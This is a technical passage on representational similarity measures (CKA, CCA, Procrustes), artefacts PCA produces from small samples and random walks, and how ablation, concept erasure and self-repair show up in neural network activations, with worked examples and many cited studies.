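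Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, objected to averaging the canonical correlations with equal weights. They suspected that many of the directions were noise, because the corresponding correlations kept changing long after a network's performance had settled. Their projection-weighted version, PWCCA, gives each canonical correlation ρ_i the weight α_i = Σ_j |⟨h_i, z_j⟩|, where h_i is the canonical variable and z_j is the vector of unit j's outputs. This gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity.

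CCA returns the same value after any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions and squeezes others. Raising the variance along the third axis of the example from 1 to 100 would leave every canonical correlation at 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure with this invariance gives the same result for every activation matrix of full rank. An analyst with 1,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions would therefore learn nothing from CCA without first reducing the number of dimensions.

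### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) as the alternative. Instead of matching units, it compares how each state arranges the inputs relative to one another. For each state one forms the n × n matrix X_cX_cᵀ, which contains the dot product of every pair of centred activations. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it. It can also be computed without forming them:

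CKA = ‖X_cᵀX′_c‖² / (‖X_cᵀX_c‖ ‖X′_cᵀX′_c‖)

Rotations and uniform rescalings have no effect on the result, but uneven stretching does. Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote the formula as a sum over pairs of components, one from each state, in which each squared overlap has a weight equal to the product of the two eigenvalues. If the change only deletes components, this reduces to

CKA = √(sum of λ² over the components kept / sum of λ² over all components)

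In the example, the squared eigenvalues are 81, 16 and 1. Deleting the first axis reduces CKA from 1 to √(17/98), or 0.42, while deleting the third reduces it only to √(97/98), or 0.995. In such cases Procrustes distance depends on the eigenvalues without squaring them, so the effect of deleting an axis varies less from one axis to another. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) attributes CKA's greater sensitivity to high-variance components to this extra squaring.

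The table shows the measures for five changes. Deletion means replacing values with their average. The angles and the alignment index use the top two components, and the Procrustes values are squared distances after rescaling to length 1.

| Measure | Shift of 3 along axis 4 | Doubling | 30° turn | Axis 1 deleted | Axis 3 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of mean shift | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
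| Total variance | 14 | 56 | 14 | 5 | 13 |
| Participation ratio | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.47 | 1.74 |
| Principal angles | 0°, 0° | 0°, 0° | 0°, 30° | 0°, 90° | 0°, 0° |
| Chordal distance | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Alignment index | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.995 |

SVCCA stays at 1 even when an axis disappears, because the scores on the remaining axes still correlate perfectly with their earlier values and the average covers only the smaller set of directions. A CKA of 1 means that the distances between inputs kept their proportions, which can be true even if the representation was shifted, doubled in scale and rotated all at once. The finding that "the representation barely changed" is therefore incomplete unless the reader knows which kinds of change the measure could have detected.

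### When a rotation counts as a change

Whether a measure should ignore rotation depends on what uses the activations as input. A later layer multiplies them by a fixed weight matrix. Suppose one of its units takes its input from the second axis of the example and another from the fourth. After the 30° turn, the variance of the first unit's input drops from 4 to 3, and the other unit's input changes from a constant to a signal with variance 1. The layer's output changes even though CKA is exactly 1.

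The rotation would not affect later computation if the weights changed to compensate for it. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if a layer computes XW, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged. An ablation, a steering vector or a longer context doesn't change W, so any rotation it causes changes what later layers receive. In a transformer, many layers read the same residual stream, and the weights of all of them would have to compensate for the rotation.

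When two networks start training from different random weights, their units have no natural correspondence, as Morcos and colleagues stress. Their axes have no special relation either, so an angle between their top components would be meaningless. Comparing such networks requires Procrustes distance, CCA or CKA.

Fine-tuning falls between these cases. Both versions descend from the same weights, so their axes are comparable at the start, but later layers may have adapted to changes in earlier ones. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Read Out* that the same activation can favour different words depending on the weights used to decode it. They took a hidden state from an early training checkpoint of the language model Pythia-1B, for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", and decoded it with two versions of the final weight matrix, which turns states into word scores. The state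 favoured "is" with the checkpoint's own matrix and "are" with the matrix from the end of training.

When both versions of the network process the same inputs, two distances help show how much of the change is rotation. The average squared length of the centred activation differences includes rotation, and the Procrustes distance excludes it. For the 30° turn, the average is 2·4·(1 − cos 30°), or 1.07, and the Procrustes distance is 0, so the whole movement is rotation. Running the updated network's activations through the original network's later layers then shows whether the rotation affects their output.

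Two sets of axes can also match imperfectly even when the examples are related in a simple way. *Subspace Geometry*, a set of illustrated notes, points out that an affine map, which can stretch and shear as well as rotate, can align two point clouds even when their top subspaces are nearly perpendicular.

### How far to trust a similarity score

Kornblith and colleagues supported CKA with a test that has a known answer. They trained ten copies of a small image network from different starting weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was its counterpart. Linear CKA was correct 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the versions of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. On transformer encoders, though, every measure passed, and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

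Ding and colleagues also wanted a measure to respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore those that don't. They deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. Linear CKA exceeded this threshold only after 97% of the components had been deleted, when a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. Procrustes distance exceeded it at about 85%, and PWCCA at about 55%. But PWCCA was too sensitive to differences between seeds, placing the seventh layers of two BERTs with different seeds further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. Procrustes distance did consistently well over their wider set of tests, but on one group of models no measure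 predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data better than chance.

Removing the largest components first gives very different results. *Geometric Stability* (2026) built synthetic activations whose singular values fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Removing only the first component lowered CKA from 1 to 0.273, and removing the first five lowered it to 0.043. A Procrustes similarity fell to 0.389 and 0.108 respectively. The deletion formula explains the CKA figures. The first component has about 61% of the variance but about 92% of the squared variance, and the square root of the remaining 8% is close to 0.27. CKA is therefore very sensitive to changes in the largest components and almost insensitive to changes in the smallest.

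The same concentration appears in language models. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) computed linear CKA between neighbouring layers of Llama-2 chat models. In the 7B model, dips in CKA tracked changes in the top three principal components, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.95 on four datasets and 0.41 on a fifth. The top ten components together showed no such pattern. A CKA curve over thousands of dimensions may in effect describe only three of them, regardless of their role in the network.

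Linear CKA can stay high after a large loss of variance if that variance was spread over many small components. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that high linear CKA implies high Procrustes similarity, which is the cosine between the two matrices after the best rotation, but this relationship is weaker in such cases. For example, if one component has variance 10 and a thousand have variance 0.1 each, deleting the thousand removes 91% of the variance. CKA is still 0.95, but Procrustes similarity drops to 0.30.

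*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that CKA can also indicate similarity that isn't there when there are many features relative to inputs. By a rough calculation, the formula for linear CKA gives about P/(n + P) instead of zero for two unrelated Gaussian clouds with n inputs and the same participation ratio P. That is 0.02 with P = 2 and 100 inputs, but 0.33 with P = 500 and 1,000 inputs.

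Noise can also lower the CKA score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) adds strong, high-dimensional noise to one of two otherwise identical representations. CKA between them falls to the order of √(k/n), where k is the number of dimensions that carry the shared signal and n is the number of inputs. For three dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.05.

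A single extreme activation can also distort the CKA score. If we draw 1,000 activations from the four-axis example and move one of them further and further away in the after state, CKA tends towards 14/(1000·√98), about 0.001, even though the other 999 have not changed. If both states contain the same extreme activation, CKA tends towards 1 regardless of the others. The result can therefore depend on whether an analyst keeps or drops the very large vectors at the first position of a text.

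Part of the sampling bias comes from comparing each input with itself, and a standard correction leaves those comparisons out. It cannot remove the bias of CKA altogether. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has any unbiased estimator. They study the distance between the two matrices of dot products instead of the angle between them, and its square does have one. With M inputs and N_X and N_Y units sampled from the two systems, the variance of the estimate is at most proportional to

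CKD²·ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y

The dimension of the input space does not appear in this rate, so complex inputs such as photographs do not by themselves require enormous samples. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that the distance is better in general. Unlike CKA, it is not normalised for scale, so the doubling in the example affects it but not CKA. The 30° turn affects neither measure.

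Even an accurate score applies only to the inputs used to compute it. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) trained representations of neural recordings from different subjects with an extra objective that rewarded similarity between subjects. CKA rose within the training batches, but on held-out data, agreement between the subjects' patterns of pairwise dissimilarity fell from 0.153 to 0.135 as the weight on that objective increased from 0 to 30. Optimising the score did not produce the shared structure it was supposed to indicate.

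A given CKA value also does not correspond to a fixed degree of similarity in behaviour. Model stitching tests function more directly. It feeds the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another, through a small trained connection, and measures how well the combination works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared the two approaches on image networks and found that CKA could deviate considerably from functional similarity on test images that the first network could not distinguish from the originals.

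No similarity measure has performed best throughout larger comparisons. ReSi, a public benchmark for these measures, covers 14 architectures, each trained with ten seeds on seven datasets of images, text and graphs. One of its tests ranks pairs of models by a similarity measure and checks the ranking against the difference in their accuracy. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which ran 24 existing measures on ReSi alongside its own, describes performance as very task-dependent. Before relying on a measure, an analyst can shift or rotate the "before" activations by a known amount, or delete a known number of dimensions, and check whether the measure changes by more than it does between two random halves of the same inputs.

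## Patterns that come from small samples and from ordered data

PCA returns a direction of greatest variance even when the activations vary equally in every direction. With few inputs, that direction can be due to chance, and two fits to the same unchanged network may give very different results. When the rows of the activation matrix have a natural order, such as successive stages of training, PCA tends to return smooth waves that are easy to mistake for phases of development.

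### Noise in a small sample

Suppose a layer has d = 4096 dimensions and its activations are pure noise, uncorrelated and with variance 1 in every direction. Every eigenvalue of the true covariance matrix is then 1. But a covariance matrix estimated from n = 400 inputs has at most 399 nonzero eigenvalues after centring. These share a total variance of about 4096, so they average about 10. According to random matrix theory, they lie between (√(d/n) − 1)² and (√(d/n) + 1)² when d and n are large. Here √(d/n) is 3.2, so they range from about 4.8 to 17.6.

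The eigenvalues of the sample covariance slope steadily downwards when plotted in order of size, although the true eigenvalues are all equal. For n = 400 inputs and d = 4096 dimensions, the participation ratio is about nd/(n + d), which is 364 instead of 4096. With 800 inputs it would be 669. An analyst who used 400 inputs for the before state and 800 for the after state would wrongly conclude that the representation had gained about 300 dimensions.

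Real activations also contain structure. The spiked covariance model describes the simplest case, in which one direction has extra variance θ on top of a noise variance of 1. If θ is below √(d/n), a limit known as the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise, and the first component is almost perpendicular to the real direction. Above the threshold, the squared cosine of the angle between the two is approximately

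cos² = (1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ), where γ = d/n

With 400 inputs, the threshold for θ is 3.2, so a direction with four times the variance of every other direction (θ = 3) would be undetectable from the first component.

A component that adds ten times the noise variance (θ = 10) is detectable, but the squared cosine between its estimated and true directions is only 0.44, so the estimate is off by 48°. A second sample of 400 inputs gives an estimate with an unrelated error. The cosine between the two estimates is the product of their cosines with the true direction, which is again 0.44, so they are about 64° apart. If an analyst used one sample before a change and the other after it, the first component would seem to have turned by 64° even if the change had no effect.

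The table shows how this improves with more inputs, for d = 4096 and θ = 10.

| Inputs | Largest noise eigenvalue | Smallest detectable θ | Squared cosine with the truth | Angle between two samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 17.6 | 3.2 | 0.44 | 64° |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 47° |
| 4,096 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 26° |
| 40,960 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 8° |

Running the same inputs through both states reduces the problem, because the two fits then share most of their sampling error. If the network has not changed, the activation matrices are equal and the angle is zero. But both estimates may still be 48° from the direction a larger sample would give, so the comparison holds for those 400 inputs but may not hold for others.

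Variance in real activations is also spread very unevenly across components. A component with a thousand times the noise variance doesn't need a large sample. With 400 inputs, two independent estimates of its direction would differ by about 8°. The first few components of a language model's activations may therefore be reliable even when the twentieth is mostly noise. But the formulas assume independent rows, and tokens from the same text resemble one another, so 4,000 tokens from 40 texts contain less information than 4,000 from separate texts.

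### Random walks

*The purposeful drunkard*, an essay on overinterpreting random data, calls the random walk the null hypothesis for any ordered data with memory. In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA does to a random walk when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps.

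Random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to one another. If each step has length 1, the dot product of the positions after s and t steps is therefore close to the number of steps they have in common, which is the smaller of s and t. The table of dot products is almost the same for every such walk, and it determines the scores. After centring, the score on component k after t of n steps is proportional to

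cos(πkt/n)

and the component's explained variance is 6/(π²k²). The first component has 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found excellent agreement with the formulas. A two-dimensional plot of pure noise, accumulated over time, can thus "explain" 76% of the variance.

Plotting the second score against the first also gives a parabola, because cos 2a = 2cos²a − 1 makes the second score a quadratic function of the first. The parabola turns exactly halfway through the walk, although nothing distinctive happens at that point. Other pairs of components give Lissajous curves, the looping figures traced by two oscillations at right angles. The parabola is a form of the horseshoe or arch effect, which appears when samples lie along a gradient and each resembles mainly its neighbours. PCA then bends the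 gradient into a second dimension, because the two ends differ from the middle as well as from each other.

Researchers have come across these curves unexpectedly in network training. According to hardmath123's *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a 2016 paper that ran PCA on saved copies of a network's weights reported oscillations that were hard to explain. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein directly compared a random walk with the training path of ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights. In the middle of training, the two looked almost identical. The variances of the components also matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, particularly at the end of training. A random walk with steady drift behaves this way because the first component captures the drift and the others look like those of a walk without drift.

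### Checkpoints, layers and tokens

These results concern weights, but the same algebra applies to activations or outputs recorded at successive checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training). A network that accumulates many unrelated small changes should produce a large first component and an arch.

A long random walk without drift, measured from its start and analysed with uncentred PCA, puts 8/π² (81%) of its squared movement on the first component. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) applied the same analysis to the weights of each block in a small language model during training, found 78% to 81% on the first component, and called the path "overwhelmingly one-dimensional". A share this size does not distinguish drift from a random walk. Rescaling every row to length 1, as Xu does elsewhere in the paper, does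 not distinguish them either. A long walk then puts about 69% and 13% on the first two components, and Xu reports about 71% and 12%.

Other results in the study are harder to attribute to a random walk, which makes them better evidence about the path than the 81% figure. The main direction of the first 4,000 training steps and that of the remaining 6,000 had a cosine of 0.32, whereas the main directions of two separate stretches of a high-dimensional random walk would have a cosine near 0. When the training algorithm was changed to stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the first component accounted for 100% of the variance over an early stretch of training, as it would for movement in a straight line.

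In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used a separate measurement to corroborate a bend in the path. They trained 24 small transformers, each on a different number of rules, to infer a linear rule from examples in the input. They fitted one PCA to the outputs of all the models at 2,203 checkpoints each. With an intermediate number of rules, the path first bent towards a general method that works for any rule, then turned towards one that relies on memorised rules.

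Carroll and colleagues warn that such turning points may not mean anything, because Brownian motion produces them too. They interpret theirs as real because the turns occurred when each model's error on unfamiliar rules was lowest. They also found that evenly spaced checkpoints produced different curves from logarithmically spaced ones, which are denser early in training. PCA gives every row equal weight, so a period with more checkpoints has more influence on the axes.

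The path of one token through the layers raises the same problem, because the residual stream is a running sum of what the layers add. If the additions were similar in length and nearly perpendicular, the path would form an arch that bends near the middle layer, and the bend could be mistaken for a boundary between two stages of processing. In a real network the additions differ in length, which distorts the arch but does not necessarily remove it. Activations can also vary gradually along a text, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Mixing the vectors of neighbouring words can produce a regular grid.

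### Phantom oscillations

Principal components can also be waves when the data does not come from a random walk. If the covariance between two positions depends only on how far apart they are, the covariance matrix is constant along each diagonal, and its eigenvectors are approximately sine and cosine waves. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the corresponding result for physical systems with the same statistics at every site of a lattice. The components correspond to waves across the lattice, and their eigenvalues are given by the Fourier transform of the data, which measures the strength of each wave.

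PCA can return oscillating components from data that contain no oscillations, an effect Shinn named in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Dyer and Kording explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023) that this happens when signals are smooth in time or space, or when brief signals are shifted relative to one another. They add that very different datasets can share the same smoothness and so yield similar components, which makes it hard to tell from the components what produced them.

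The shifted case is simple enough to derive. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all follow one signal z(t) with different strengths a_i and slightly different delays. For a small time shift τ_i, the response of neuron i is

y_i(t) = a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

Without the shifts, the activity would lie along a single direction. The shifts add a second direction, in which the activity follows the rate of change z′(t). The units of an artificial network could produce the same effect if they all followed one learning curve but some lagged behind others. The rate of change of an S-shaped learning curve rises and then falls, so a plot of two components would show an arch even though there was only one underlying process.

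Economists face a related problem with variables that depend strongly on their own past. In *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) warn that combining many such variables makes spurious relationships a serious risk in PCA.

A wave can still be real. In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei and found that the learned vectors for successive proton and neutron numbers formed a helix. They considered whether the helix was a phantom oscillation, and noted that in phantom oscillations each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance. Their components also separated even from odd numbers, which smoothness would not produce.

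Kitouni and colleagues also reduced the activations to their leading components, and the network kept most of its accuracy. Those components therefore carry useful information, but the same result would occur if they held only a smooth ordering of the numbers, whatever shape PCA gave it. Altering the helix gave more specific evidence. Stretching it along its axis moved the predictions by a constant amount, while widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predicted energies.

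### A procedure for checking a result

The controls below deal with different sources of error. The first five concern sampling and chance, and the last concerns order.

1. Refit on split halves. Divide the inputs at random into halves A and B, keeping tokens from the same text together. Compare the before-state components from A with the before-state components from B, then with the after-state components from B. The change has an effect beyond sampling error only if the second comparison gives clearly larger angles over many random splits. Halves are noisier than the full sample: in the example with θ = 10, first components from two halves of 200 inputs would be 75° apart.

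2. Bootstrap the measure. Draw n inputs with replacement, use the same draw for both states, and recompute the angle, shift or participation ratio. The spread over a thousand draws indicates its uncertainty. When d is much larger than n, repeated inputs inflate the leading eigenvalues, so the bootstrap is most reliable for components that stand well clear of the noise.

3. Shuffle the labels. For paired activations, swap "before" and "after" at random for each input, which flips the sign of that input's activation difference, and repeat the whole analysis. This tests whether the inputs move in a consistent direction. To test the components themselves, shuffle each column of the activation matrix separately, which preserves every unit's variance and destroys the correlations. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of simulated neurons, tested explained variance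 with 10,000 permutations and took as its p-value the fraction of permuted values that exceeded the real one. Parallel analysis, which SOCR, a set of University of Michigan course materials, lists among the ways to choose the number of components, similarly keeps only components that exceed those of comparable random data.

4. Compare with random subspaces of equal size. Ten random directions in 4096 dimensions capture 0.24% of the variance on average, so almost any fitted subspace will beat them. Random subspaces drawn according to the covariance of the data, as Elsayed and colleagues used for the motor cortex, are a more demanding baseline. The same applies to ablations, where removing ten random directions may do little simply because the activations barely vary along them.

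5. Measure explained variance on held-out inputs. In the pure-noise example, the first component has a variance of 17.6 in the inputs used to fit it and 1 in new inputs. With θ = 10, the figures are 22.3 and 5.4, while the variance along the true direction is 11. Components that describe general structure lose little on new inputs.

6. Simulate walks for anything with an order. Shuffling the columns destroys the memory between rows, so it makes the test too easy, and shuffling whole rows does not affect the components at all. A better baseline keeps the real steps between checkpoints or layers, flips the sign of each at random and adds them up again. This preserves the lengths of the steps and removes any consistent drift. The simulated paths must go through the same centring, rescaling and spacing as the real one. A turn in the real path deserves attention if it occurs where the simulated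 paths do not turn, and especially if a separate measurement changes at the same point.

A component can pass these tests without corresponding to any single cause. In *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis*, Hope, Price and colleagues (2024) generated data by mixing two, five or ten known sources into 100 observed variables. They counted a component as valid only if it correlated significantly with one source, and more strongly with that source than with any other. On average, 29.9% of components were valid with 100 samples and 45.1% with 1,000. The rate was 57.9% for two sources and 19.8% for ten. Neither the variance a component explained nor its replication in an independent sample reliably predicted whether it matched a source. For example, a stable mixture of two correlated sources will reappear in every large sample.

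## What an ablation does to the picture, at its site and further on

Some patterns in a before-and-after plot come from the ablation itself rather than from chance or the network's response to the change. At the layer where an ablation acts, one can calculate its effect on the activations from the intact network alone. The network's response begins only in later layers.

### The covariance after an ablation

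Let r be a direction of length 1. Directional ablation replaces each activation x with Px, where P = I − rrᵀ, and the covariance matrix C becomes

PCP = C − r(Cr)ᵀ − (Cr)rᵀ + (rᵀCr)rrᵀ

The total variance falls by exactly rᵀCr, which is the variance along r. The variance along any direction perpendicular to r stays the same. If r is a principal component with eigenvalue λ, then Cr = λr and the formula reduces to C − λrrᵀ. That component disappears, and the others keep their directions and variances.

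If r is not a principal component, the ablation also removes the correlations between r and other directions, which rotates the remaining components. The two-unit layer in the first worked example had a covariance matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Fixing its first unit at a constant changes the rows to (0, 0) and (0, 5). The new first component is the axis of the second unit, 45° from the old one. Along the axes fitted before the ablation, the variance falls from 9 to 2.5 on the first component and rises from 1 to 2.5 on the second. Both the rotation and the rise follow from deleting one unit, though an analyst might interpret the rotation as a reorganisation and the rise as new structure.

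Zero ablation replaces the score r·x with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with r·μ. The two results differ by the same vector, (r·μ)r, for every input, so they have the same covariance but different means. In the example, where the original mean is (10, 2), zero ablation moves the centre of the cloud to (0, 2), and mean ablation leaves it in place.

Two other replacements are common. Resample ablation uses the score from another randomly chosen input. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that does the least damage to the network's output.

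| Ablation | Replacement for r·x | Mean afterwards | Covariance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | μ − (r·μ)r | PCP |
| Mean | r·μ | μ | PCP |
| Optimal | a* | μ + (a* − r·μ)r | PCP |
| Resample | score of a random input | μ | PCP + (rᵀCr)rrᵀ |

Resampling the activation along r keeps its variance but removes its correlation with everything else. In the example, both units then have a variance of 5 and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio rises from 1.22 to 2 even though the ablation has destroyed information.

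A collapse along r at the ablation site therefore follows from the definition of the ablation and is not evidence about the network. PCA on the activation differences has the same problem. Under zero ablation, every difference equals −(r·x)r, so one component explains all the variance regardless of what the network uses r for.

Removing a whole module is slightly different, because other layers also write to the residual stream along the same directions. If m is the module's output and h the stream after the module has added it, the variance along a direction u becomes

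Var(u·h) − 2Cov(u·h, u·m) + Var(u·m)

This variance can exceed the original if the module was cancelling part of what earlier layers wrote. But it too depends only on activations from the intact network.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Researchers often choose the directions to remove so that a linear probe can no longer detect some labelled property. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) for this purpose. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label. With two classes, each round removes one direction. After 35 rounds on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased and female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached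 85.0%.

A single projection can sometimes replace these many rounds. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) used one projection to remove the difference between the class means. This gave comparable protection against linear classifiers and disturbed the rest of the space less.

This works because, as *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves, no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The "if" part follows from Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the means coincide, the classifier gives the same output at each of them, so it can't beat a constant guess. INLP removes the classifier's weight vector instead of the mean difference.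 The two generally point in different directions because the classifier also adjusts for correlations between units, so some of the mean difference remains after each round.

LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, is the smallest edit that makes the class means equal:

x′ = x − C^(1/2) Q C^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Reading from the right, the edit subtracts the mean and rescales the cloud so that its variance is 1 in every direction. Q then projects onto the directions that correlate with the labels, C^(1/2) undoes the rescaling, and the edit subtracts the result from x. (If C has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) For two classes whose means differ by a vector m, this becomes

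x′ = x − m · mᵀC⁻¹(x − μ) / (mᵀC⁻¹m)

LEACE moves every activation along m, by a distance that also depends on the activation's components in other directions. Suppose two classes together have the covariance matrix of the two-unit example, and their means differ only in the first unit. LEACE replaces that unit's deviation from its mean with 0.8 times the second unit's deviation, the best linear prediction from the second unit. This removes 1.8 units of variance, while directional ablation removes 5. The first unit still has a variance of 3.2, so the plot shows no collapse along m even though a linear probe now fails.

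The guarantee applies to convex losses, such as the one used to train a logistic regression. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when the class means are equal, a linear score can still rank pairs of examples by class better than chance. Suppose every member of one class scores 0, while members of the other score 1 two-thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both means are 0, but the second class has the higher score in two-thirds of comparisons. Equal means over a whole data set also don't imply equal means within its parts. Ravfogel and colleagues note that after gender is removed from a data set of many professions, it might still be recoverable among nurses alone.

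The erasure method can change the conclusion of an experiment. Belrose and colleagues compared two methods, LEACE and INLP, for removing part-of-speech information (18 categories) from one layer of BERT at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left the categories partly predictable. The damage to BERT's word predictions peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. Because INLP removed so many dimensions, its peak is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information.

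### Following the change into later layers

Early ablation studies of neural networks borrowed the method from neuroscience. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, trained a network five times to guide a metal loop along a wire. In each trained network, they silenced ten groups of neurons in turn and recorded how the steering outputs changed for 24 images. The 50 ablations fell into six clusters, each with members from at least four of the five networks. They used PCA only to plot these clusters, and applied it to the outputs rather than the activations.

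Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared activations layer by layer. They used UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and aligned the plots with a Procrustes fit. They silenced half the units in the first layer of a network that classifies handwritten Japanese characters. Accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points on one character and by 0.4 on another. Yet the classes remained about as well separated as before in every layer except the output, so the plots of the intermediate layers showed little sign of the errors.

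A linear version of this comparison starts by fitting PCA to the intact network's activations at a later layer. One then runs the ablated network on the same inputs and computes each activation difference d_i at that layer. With the top k intact components as the columns of W, each difference splits into a part inside the old subspace and a part outside it:

|d_i|² = |Wᵀd_i|² + |d_i − WWᵀd_i|²

Axes fitted to the activations from before the ablation show only the first part. Summing each part over all inputs gives the share of the movement that lies inside the subspace.

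The natural baseline for the share of the movement inside the subspace is the share of variance that the same components explain on held-out inputs. If the activations have covariance C, the difference between two unrelated activations has covariance 2C, so on average the subspace contains the same share of that difference as of the variance. Suppose the components explain 90% of the variance but contain only 30% of the movement. Then 70% of the movement lies in directions that usually account for only 10% of the differences between inputs, so the ablation has moved the activations in a way that a change of input usually would not. The share of movement in the subspace does not depend on the size of the movement, so the size needs reporting too.

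Because modules add their outputs to the residual stream, the difference at the ablation site would pass unchanged to every later layer if the later modules' outputs stayed the same. Subtracting the site difference from the difference at a later layer therefore leaves the sum of the changes in the outputs of the modules in between. If an ablation lowers a token's score along r by 5 at the site, but the score is only 2 lower ten layers on, the modules in between have added back 3. This works only for an ablation at a single site. If the analyst removes r again at every layer, the removal itself causes the collapse along r at each one.

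Erasing a property from many layers also requires a new fit at each one, because each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer. Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE to the first layer, pass the edited activations on, fit LEACE to the second, and so on. Removing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B this way raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. An older method that does not adjust for correlations between units raised the loss to 3.24, which is worse than predicting tokens from their overall frequency (2.90). Anyone using only the older method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

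### Self-repair

An ablated part may have been important even if later layers change little, because later components may have compensated for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens while the network processes a single input, without any change to the weights, whereas the weights do change when a part is ablated during training.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how later layers respond to an ablation in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They computed each layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. When they ablated an attention layer, the direct effect of a later attention layer often increased. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred word's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of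 the lost score.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads, the parallel units of an attention module, on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 to the score and its removal lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The amount varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

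Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than from any attention head or MLP. Before computing word scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the division amplifies what remains. By a rough estimate, this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. Rushing and Nanda examined one head closely and found that, on the tokens where it mattered most, ablating it shortened the stream in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

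These mechanisms would look different from one another in a PCA plot. If a later head writes what the ablated head would have written, the activations move back towards their intact positions. Repair through normalisation does not appear in a plot of the residual stream before the final division. Because a word's score depends on only one direction in the stream, later components can restore the score while the activations stay displaced in other directions. An ablation can therefore move the activations a long way in the plot while hardly changing the output.

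### Activations outside their usual range

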